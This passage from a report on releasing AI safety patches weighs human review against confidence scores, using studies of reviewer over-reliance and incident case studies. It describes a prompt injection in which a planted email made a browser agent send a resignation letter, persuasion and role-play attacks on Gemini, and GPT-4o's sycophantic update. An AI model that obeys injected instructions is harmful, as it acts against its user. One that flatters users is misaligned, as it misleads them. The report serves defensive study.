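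A pipeline could create the same problem by scoring only three of the four claims about a patch. If the report has no score for damage elsewhere, a reviewer may assume that there isn't any. A clearer explanation may not be enough, since the clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message before they could continue. Experience might help more, since clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments with AI than without it, while the others missed 13 points more. However, the experienced group also included more physicians.

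### Showing the confidence score

Showing reviewers the confidence score that triggered their review could make them less accurate when the AI is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested ten groups of raters, who saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The fact-checker's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, but when its verdict was wrong, raters who saw both the verdict and the confidence score did worse than raters who had no help. Raters who saw only the wrong verdict did not do significantly worse than those who had no help.

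Raters benefited most from seeing evidence without the AI system's verdict. When they saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the system had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had judged incorrectly. For a patch, the equivalent would be a list of the recorded requests that a filter would now block, without the judge's opinion of them.

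The raters improved with practice, and in a later round the evidence no longer helped them. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate in that round. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, the 91.3% accuracy reached by combining the AI system with raters who saw evidence. The figure for raters without help was 89.3%, but they had worked earlier. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% when the raters had no help.

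A calibrated score can encourage omissions because it describes a group of cases without identifying which ones are wrong. Bono told analysts that the phishing agent's all-clears were right 95% of the time, and this was exactly the rate in their queues. The analysts therefore had good reason to accept each all-clear, but the figure didn't help them find the false one.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On low-confidence questions, this raised human accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI model's own. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI model was wrong, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

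A badly calibrated score would presumably mislead people more, at least at first. Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI system. But learning this requires feedback, and patch reviewers may not find out that a patch was bad for months, if ever.

### Why people miss rare faults

Even without AI advice, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which reducing prevalence from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

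The effect seems to get stronger as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes. They separated two quantities:

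- Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else.
- The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target.

When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Professional radiologists and airport screeners showed the same effect.

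The standard formulas show what this could do to a patch queue. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

share of bad patches missed = Φ(c − d′/2)

share of good patches rejected = Φ(−c − d′/2)

Take a reviewer who makes 10% errors of each kind when half the patches are bad, which means d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. If c rises to 0.76 because bad patches have become rare, the reviewer misses 30% of bad patches but rejects only 2% of good ones. In a queue of 1,000 patches with 20 bad ones:

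| Criterion | Bad patches missed | Good patches rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| c = 0.76 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The higher criterion is sensible if both mistakes are equally bad, and it does harm only if missing a bad patch is more than about 20 times as bad as rejecting a good one. With the earlier costs of 100 for a bad release and 20 for a wrong rejection, the ratio is only 5, so the reviewer is right to become more lenient. But the same leniency is a serious mistake for a checkpoint that could do 10,000 in damage.

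False all-clears may work similarly. Bono's figures imply a d′ of about 1.3 for analysts without AI and 1.2 with the agent's verdicts, so their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones hardly changed. They mainly needed more evidence to call an email malicious once the agent had cleared it. They also recognised 86% of harmless emails, up from 65%.

The effect on patch reviewers may be smaller than the laboratory studies found. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every case whether they were right, which constantly reminded them how rare targets were.

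Without feedback, the opposite can happen in some sorting tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people began to include borderline cases in a category once it became rare. Reviewers who rarely see a bad patch might therefore start to reject harmless ones for trivial reasons. Patch review is at least as much like sorting as like searching a picture, so a team should measure which way its own reviewers drift.

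### Does a queue of doubtful patches help?

Sending only low-scoring patches to human reviewers raises the share of bad patches in their queue, which should make the reviewers more alert. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patches are bad, and 200 score low enough to be sent for review, including 35 of the bad ones. The share of bad patches in the queue is then 17.5%, compared with 5% if people reviewed every patch.

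If reviewers would miss 30% of the 50 bad patches in the full queue, 15 would get through. If they miss only 20% in the shorter queue, they let through 7 of its 35 bad patches, but another 15 have already shipped without review, for a total of 22. Routing saves 80% of the review work but lets more bad patches through. Full review catches 70% of bad patches, so to match it, routing would have to send reviewers 87.5% of them (0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7).

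The fall to 20% is also optimistic. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined set low prevalence at 2% to 5%, so there is little evidence on the effect of raising prevalence from 5% to 17.5%. Jain and colleagues' raters were right on 81% of all sentences but only 71% of the deferred ones. A similar drop in accuracy on patches could cancel any gain in alertness.

Routing also makes bad patches rarer among those that ship automatically. In this example, only 15 of those 800 patches (1.9%) are bad. Because bad patches are so rare, people who audit a random sample may miss a larger share of them than usual, so a statistical guarantee would need even more audits that find no faults.

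### A randomised trial of routing by score

The Swedish MASAI trial tested routing by AI score in breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

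In the AI-supported group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screening rounds. A high rate suggests that screening is missing cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

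AI-supported screening also found more cancers at the time of the scan, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the screening took 44% less reading work, with no significant rise in false positives. These results are strong evidence for using a score to decide how much human attention a case gets.

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial is not evidence for removing people. On Norwegian scans, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and lower scores to the rest. If the same were true in MASAI, skipping human review of scans that scored below 10 could have missed about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, or 44 in the AI-supported group, which is four times the difference in interval cancers between the two groups.

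The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the scans. The closest equivalent for patches would be to give high-scoring ones one reviewer and the rest two. Few teams have enough reviewers to do that for patches, but it might be practical for checkpoints.

### Reviewers change over time

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days, but patch reviewers would do the job for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' code on GitHub through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last.

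The same reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people in the same repositories fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June. Yu and colleagues also found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, but hardly at all with the calendar date.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, meaning that reviewers stopped looking as closely. But the study did not measure code quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. Reviewers who approved more also commented less, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of less effort. Better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers have less to say about a change with nothing wrong with it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the later approvals let through more bugs.

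Differences between reviewers can be much larger than these changes. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three security analysts reviewed the same queue of alerts. One escalated 62% of them, another 24% and the third 17%, and their agreement was close to chance. If patch reviewers differ this much, whether a patch is approved may depend more on who reviews it than on its score, and a router that uses one average miss rate will be wrong for nearly every reviewer.

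### Remedies

One simple way to reduce over-reliance on an AI system is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the system's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked. A team could then send a patch to a second reviewer whenever the two verdicts differ.

Reviewers who don't see the software's guess still won't catch its mistakes on cases they independently get wrong too. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw no guess were right on 66% of the photos the AI system got right but only 51% of those it got wrong.

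Limiting the queue is often recommended but has little experimental support. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) concluded that a heavier review load reduces motivation, but it relied on developers' opinions rather than measurements. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, but waiting time had no clear link with approval. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, which would take little effort, but they didn't test either.

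*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies for the prevalence effect, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like a target eliminated the effect, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. A reviewer who picks the most suspicious patch in each batch might have the same trouble deciding whether to reject it.

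Adding known targets to the queue has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers, and telling the students afterwards whether they had been right, helped them find more of the real targets without more false alarms. This worked equally well whether the added displays came in one block or were scattered through the task as extra targets.

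The benefit depended on how closely the seeds resembled the real targets. When students searched for two letters, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often among the seeds. Seeding a queue with overbroad filter rules might therefore help reviewers spot other overbroad rules but not a checkpoint that behaves well only during tests. Since attackers keep changing their methods, seeds taken from old failures may do little to help reviewers catch new ones.

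Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not lead to more detections than having two people read each scan.

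Seeding also takes work. To raise the share of bad patches from 2% to 10% in a queue of 1,000, a team would need to add 89 seeds and make sure that none shipped if a reviewer approved it. Fewer seeds can still be useful for measuring how often reviewers miss bad patches. Many countries require airports to project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, partly to track how many each screener finds. A team that seeded 50 bad patches over a few months could estimate its own miss rate to within about 13 percentage points, and use that estimate instead of a guess when setting its threshold.

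## Deployed systems: updates released by score or automatic check

Some companies release updates to live systems after mostly automatic checks, and a few have published detailed reports on updates that went wrong. AI companies have revealed less about how they decide to release a safety patch.

### A browser agent retrained against its own attacker

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. The main threat to it is prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated red teaming to find these attacks and train the agent to resist them.

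The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. Before choosing an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to improve the draft, and can repeat the process several times. Outsiders have less information for improving their attacks because they can't see the agent's reasoning.

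In one attack, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new checkpoint on attacks of this kind, prioritizing those that still worked, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. It then released the checkpoint to all Atlas users.

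OpenAI does not say who approved the release or what score the checkpoint had to reach. It also gives no attack success rates from before and after the training, or figures on side effects, such as whether the agent now ignores legitimate instructions in a colleague's email. The company may have checked all of this. But a new checkpoint is the kind of patch that needed the highest threshold in the earlier examples, and outsiders can't tell from this account whether this one met such a threshold.

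Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests in which some Gemini models act as attackers and others as judges, producing thousands of examples of bad behaviour per hour. Google reports that this has greatly shortened the time from finding a problem to fixing it, because the examples quickly become test and training sets.

At Google, a group separate from the model's developers runs further tests before a release. It tells the developers its general findings but keeps the prompts secret so that they can't train the model to pass the tests. The results go to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review. People therefore take part in approving new models, but Google does not say whether smaller safety updates get the same review, or what result would block a release. Google mentions launch thresholds for child safety but does not give their values.

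Google also published results for one fix, which trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. Across 500 new conversations, the test measured how often an email with injected instructions got the model to send out a user's private information.

| Type of attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random characters to the instruction | 84.4% | 4.2% |
| Rewrites the instruction to be more persuasive | 96.2% | 40.8% |
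| Invents scenarios, such as role-play | 82.2% | 53.6% |

Other differences between the two models may explain some of the improvement. But a confidence score based only on the first attack would have made the fix look nearly complete, even though another attack still worked more than half the time.

### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update was a new checkpoint, though not a safety patch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed the company's checks.

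The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automatic behaviour tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

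The trial with users probably had the same weakness as the training, because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on these ratings whether or not its answers are better. The testers, who were the only independent check, noticed something, but they had only an impression and the numbers were favourable.

The rollout began on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

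### Dependabot's compatibility score

Most software uses packages written by other people. A new version of a package can fix a vulnerability, but it can also break programs that rely on the old one. Dependabot, a tool on the code-hosting site GitHub, proposes these updates automatically and gives some of them a compatibility score. This score is probably the closest everyday equivalent to a confidence score on a safety patch.

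GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* defines the score as the percentage of automatic test runs that passed when other public projects made the same update. If 50 projects moved from version 2.1 of a package to version 2.2, and the tests passed in 47 of them, the score is 94%. Dependabot counts only projects whose tests passed before the update, and shows a score only when there are at least five of them.

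This score records what happened when people tried the patch, unlike a model's rating of its own work. But it is hard to get enough records. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) found that only 17% of 618,045 updates with at least one test run had the required five. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found scores on just 3.4% of the 540,665 updates that Dependabot had proposed to 1,823 active projects. Both datasets are several years old, so scores may be more common now.

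The shortage is partly because each pair of versions is counted separately. Combining similar starting versions would have raised the 17% to as much as 78%, at the risk of mixing updates that behave differently. There is even less data to combine for safety patches, because a developer usually writes them for one system and nobody else tries them first.

The scores that do exist are hard to tell apart, because about three-quarters of them are above 90%. They can also rest on very little evidence. An update that passed five runs out of five scores 100% and ranks above one that passed 99 out of 100. The cautious estimate that LiSA uses for its guardrail rules would give the first about 0.61 and the second 0.95.

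A run can also pass when the update is faulty. In about 1% of the cases that counted towards a score, the project ran only irrelevant checks, such as one that adds a label. These runs passed 94% of the time, compared with 88% for runs that at least tried to build the software. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* also cites an experiment in which projects' tests caught only 47% of the faults researchers planted in packages the projects used directly. If real faults are as hard to catch, and every failed run is due to a real fault, a score of 95% means about 89% of the updates are sound.

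Both studies compared the scores with whether developers merged the update (accepted it into their project). Neither measured whether high-scoring updates break less often. The score predicted merging with an AUROC of only 0.62, compared with 0.76 for a project's own history with past updates. Developers merged 30% of updates that scored below 80%, 84% of those from 95% up to 100%, and 80% of those with a perfect score. The slight drop at the top may be because some perfect scores were based on few runs. Merging is also a poor measure of quality, since developers can accept bad updates and ignore good ones.

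In practice, projects rely more on their own tests. In a survey for *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, 85% of 131 developers agreed that they respond quickly when they can merge an update safely. One wrote that 99.99% of updates merge automatically because the project has tests, but several warned that this works only with good tests. Across all the projects studied, developers merged about 70% of proposed updates, typically within four hours.

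For a safety patch, the equivalent test would be to replay attacks and recorded harmless requests on the system that will use the patch. A high score from someone else's system would be weaker evidence. The AI-written security patches that stopped the exploit but left the bug show that passing such tests is still far from proof of a fix.

### The validator that expected 21 inputs

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' Windows computers. The company's Falcon software checks computer activity against patterns that suggest an attack, and CrowdStrike sends out new patterns as attackers change their methods. The faulty update contained such patterns, so it was much like a new filter rule.

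CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs listed in the definition for one family of patterns and the 20 that the software on customers' computers supplied. Earlier patterns in the family and all 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. CrowdStrike later wrote a pattern that required a specific value. The validator, an automatic check before release, was written as if all 21 inputs would be supplied, so it passed the file. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

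According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file because of its earlier tests, its trust in the validator and the success of previous patterns in the family. None of these covered a specific value in the 21st input. The record of success was also only four releases long. LiSA's estimate would give four successes out of four a confidence of about 0.55, assuming the fifth case is like the others.

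CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed took longer to recover. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number were online.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not release the patterns in stages, because it designed them for quick responses to new threats, but it has since started doing so.

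CrowdStrike's patterns did far more damage than a typical filter rule because the program that read them ran deep inside Windows, where an error could crash the whole computer. A team setting thresholds therefore has to consider what happens if a patch gives wrong answers or the software can't process it.

### Outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, it was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its filter held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and engineers began gradually raising this limit to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off, since they didn't need it at the time.

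This second change went through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. On servers with older software, it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors. Automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident within three minutes, and the engineers restored service after 25 minutes.

The engineers had followed the standard procedure for disabling a rule quickly. It had worked before, but nobody had used it on that type of rule. An operator who relies on switching off bad filter rules should therefore test the switch too.

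Cloudflare (2026) also describes an outage on 18 November 2025 that is closer to a bad guard-model update. The company uses a machine-learning classifier to recognise bots, and constantly updates it because bot operators try to evade it. An automatic update produced data that the servers couldn't read, and this data reached the whole network at once. Traffic failed for about two hours and ten minutes.

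Cloudflare now releases most internal settings gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. If servers can't read a new bot classifier, they keep the old one, and if the old one isn't available, they let traffic through unchecked. That is reasonable for bot detection, but a system that uses a guard model to screen requests about biological weapons should probably block them if neither version of the model is available.

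### The cost of waiting

These outages are a reason to release updates more slowly, but attackers have become much faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and is estimated at −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that exploitation starts before the patch is available.

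*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026. Defenders are much slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Rapid7 (2026) confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed severe vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

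AI is one reason for the speed. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, starting from only a rough idea of the bug. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software. The agents wrote exploits for two bugs disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations.

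Much of the 87 days is probably the time organisations take to install an existing patch. A company that hosts its own AI model can update every user itself, as OpenAI did with Atlas, so review makes up a larger share of the delay. One day of review is short compared with 87 days, but it is long enough for an attacker to prepare an attack that takes four hours.

The delay matters more if attackers already know about the failure. The average time to exploitation covers only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited, so it doesn't give the chance that attackers will find a particular one. Waiting until the next day may do no harm if a developer's own red teaming found a jailbreak that nobody else knows, but it leaves users exposed if people are already sharing the jailbreak online.

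### What staged rollout can replace

A staged rollout lets a team release a patch quickly while limiting the damage if the patch is bad, which lowers the damage term in the threshold formula. Suppose the first stage covers 1% of users, and a bad patch caught there does 1 unit of damage instead of 100. If monitoring misses the problem, the patch goes to everyone and does the full 100 units.

The table uses the original patch example, in which review and its delay cost 3 and reviewers miss 30% of bad patches. It assumes that the team releases every patch in stages and that monitoring catches the same share of bad patches with or without review.

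| Bad patches that monitoring catches in the first stage | Average damage from a bad patch | Skip review when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.957 |
| 20% | 80.2 | 0.947 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 0.915 |
| 80% | 20.8 | 0.794 |

Good monitoring can therefore replace a lot of review, but monitoring that catches only a fifth of bad patches barely lowers the confidence threshold for release without review. For the new checkpoint in the earlier examples, monitoring that catches 80% lowers the threshold from 0.996 to 0.979, which is still higher than most confidence scores can justify.

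Monitoring works best on sudden, obvious failures. CrowdStrike's crashes and Cloudflare's errors would have shown up within minutes on a small group of computers. GPT-4o's sycophancy was harder to notice because the first users liked it. A longer first stage might have helped, but only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval.

A patch that fails to stop an attack may produce no signal. Suppose attackers use a jailbreak 20 times a day, and the first stage of a rollout covers 1% of traffic. The patched system will face the jailbreak about once every five days. If the jailbreak still works, the guard raises no alarm, and a dashboard that counts blocked attacks may show nothing unusual. Meanwhile, the other 99% of traffic has no patch. An operator can avoid the wait by replaying attacks on the first stage, but only attacks it already knows about.

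Overbroad filters can be almost as hard to notice. An operator can count how many requests a new rule blocks, but someone has to read those requests to know how many were harmless. If a rule like the broader ones in SISF blocks a few dozen ordinary questions a day on a large service, the total number of blocked requests may barely change. Random audits can find such errors, but they take up human time that automatic release was supposed to save.

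### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old version of a system, but some of the damage may remain. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a change that was part of the company's safety programme. The change automated the previously manual removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. A badly formed query returned every customer's blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and the software began to delete them all.

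Because the software worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Many customers could then restore their own service. But for about 300 blocks, the software had deleted the settings that customers needed to do this. Engineers finished restoring those more than four hours after stopping the software. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that would stop any process that withdraws addresses too quickly or too widely. A similar limit could stop a new filter if it suddenly blocked far more requests than the old one.

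A rollback can't undo some things an AI agent has already done, such as sending a resignation letter or giving someone instructions for a weapon. It also brings back the failure that the patch was supposed to fix, possibly after the patch has drawn attackers' attention to it. A team may then have to choose between keeping a filter that blocks too many people and reopening a vulnerability that attackers know about. Having a second defence ready, such as a temporary system-prompt change, would give the team another option.

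### Missing successes and silent failures

Incident reports can't show how often automatic release goes wrong. Companies explain outages that customers noticed, but they rarely list the updates that caused no trouble. CrowdStrike's two reports, for example, don't give the number of pattern updates it had released. If it had sent out ten a day for a year before the crash, the failure rate would have been about 0.03%. That would be excellent for most filter rules but unacceptable if one failure could disable customers' computers.

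The records also leave out failures that nobody noticed. A filter that never stopped the attack it was written for causes no outage, so no company writes a report about it. The records don't show how many bad updates human reviewers stopped, either. Meta's figures for RADAR do include successful releases, but Meta likewise counts a change as bad only if engineers reverted it or it caused an incident.
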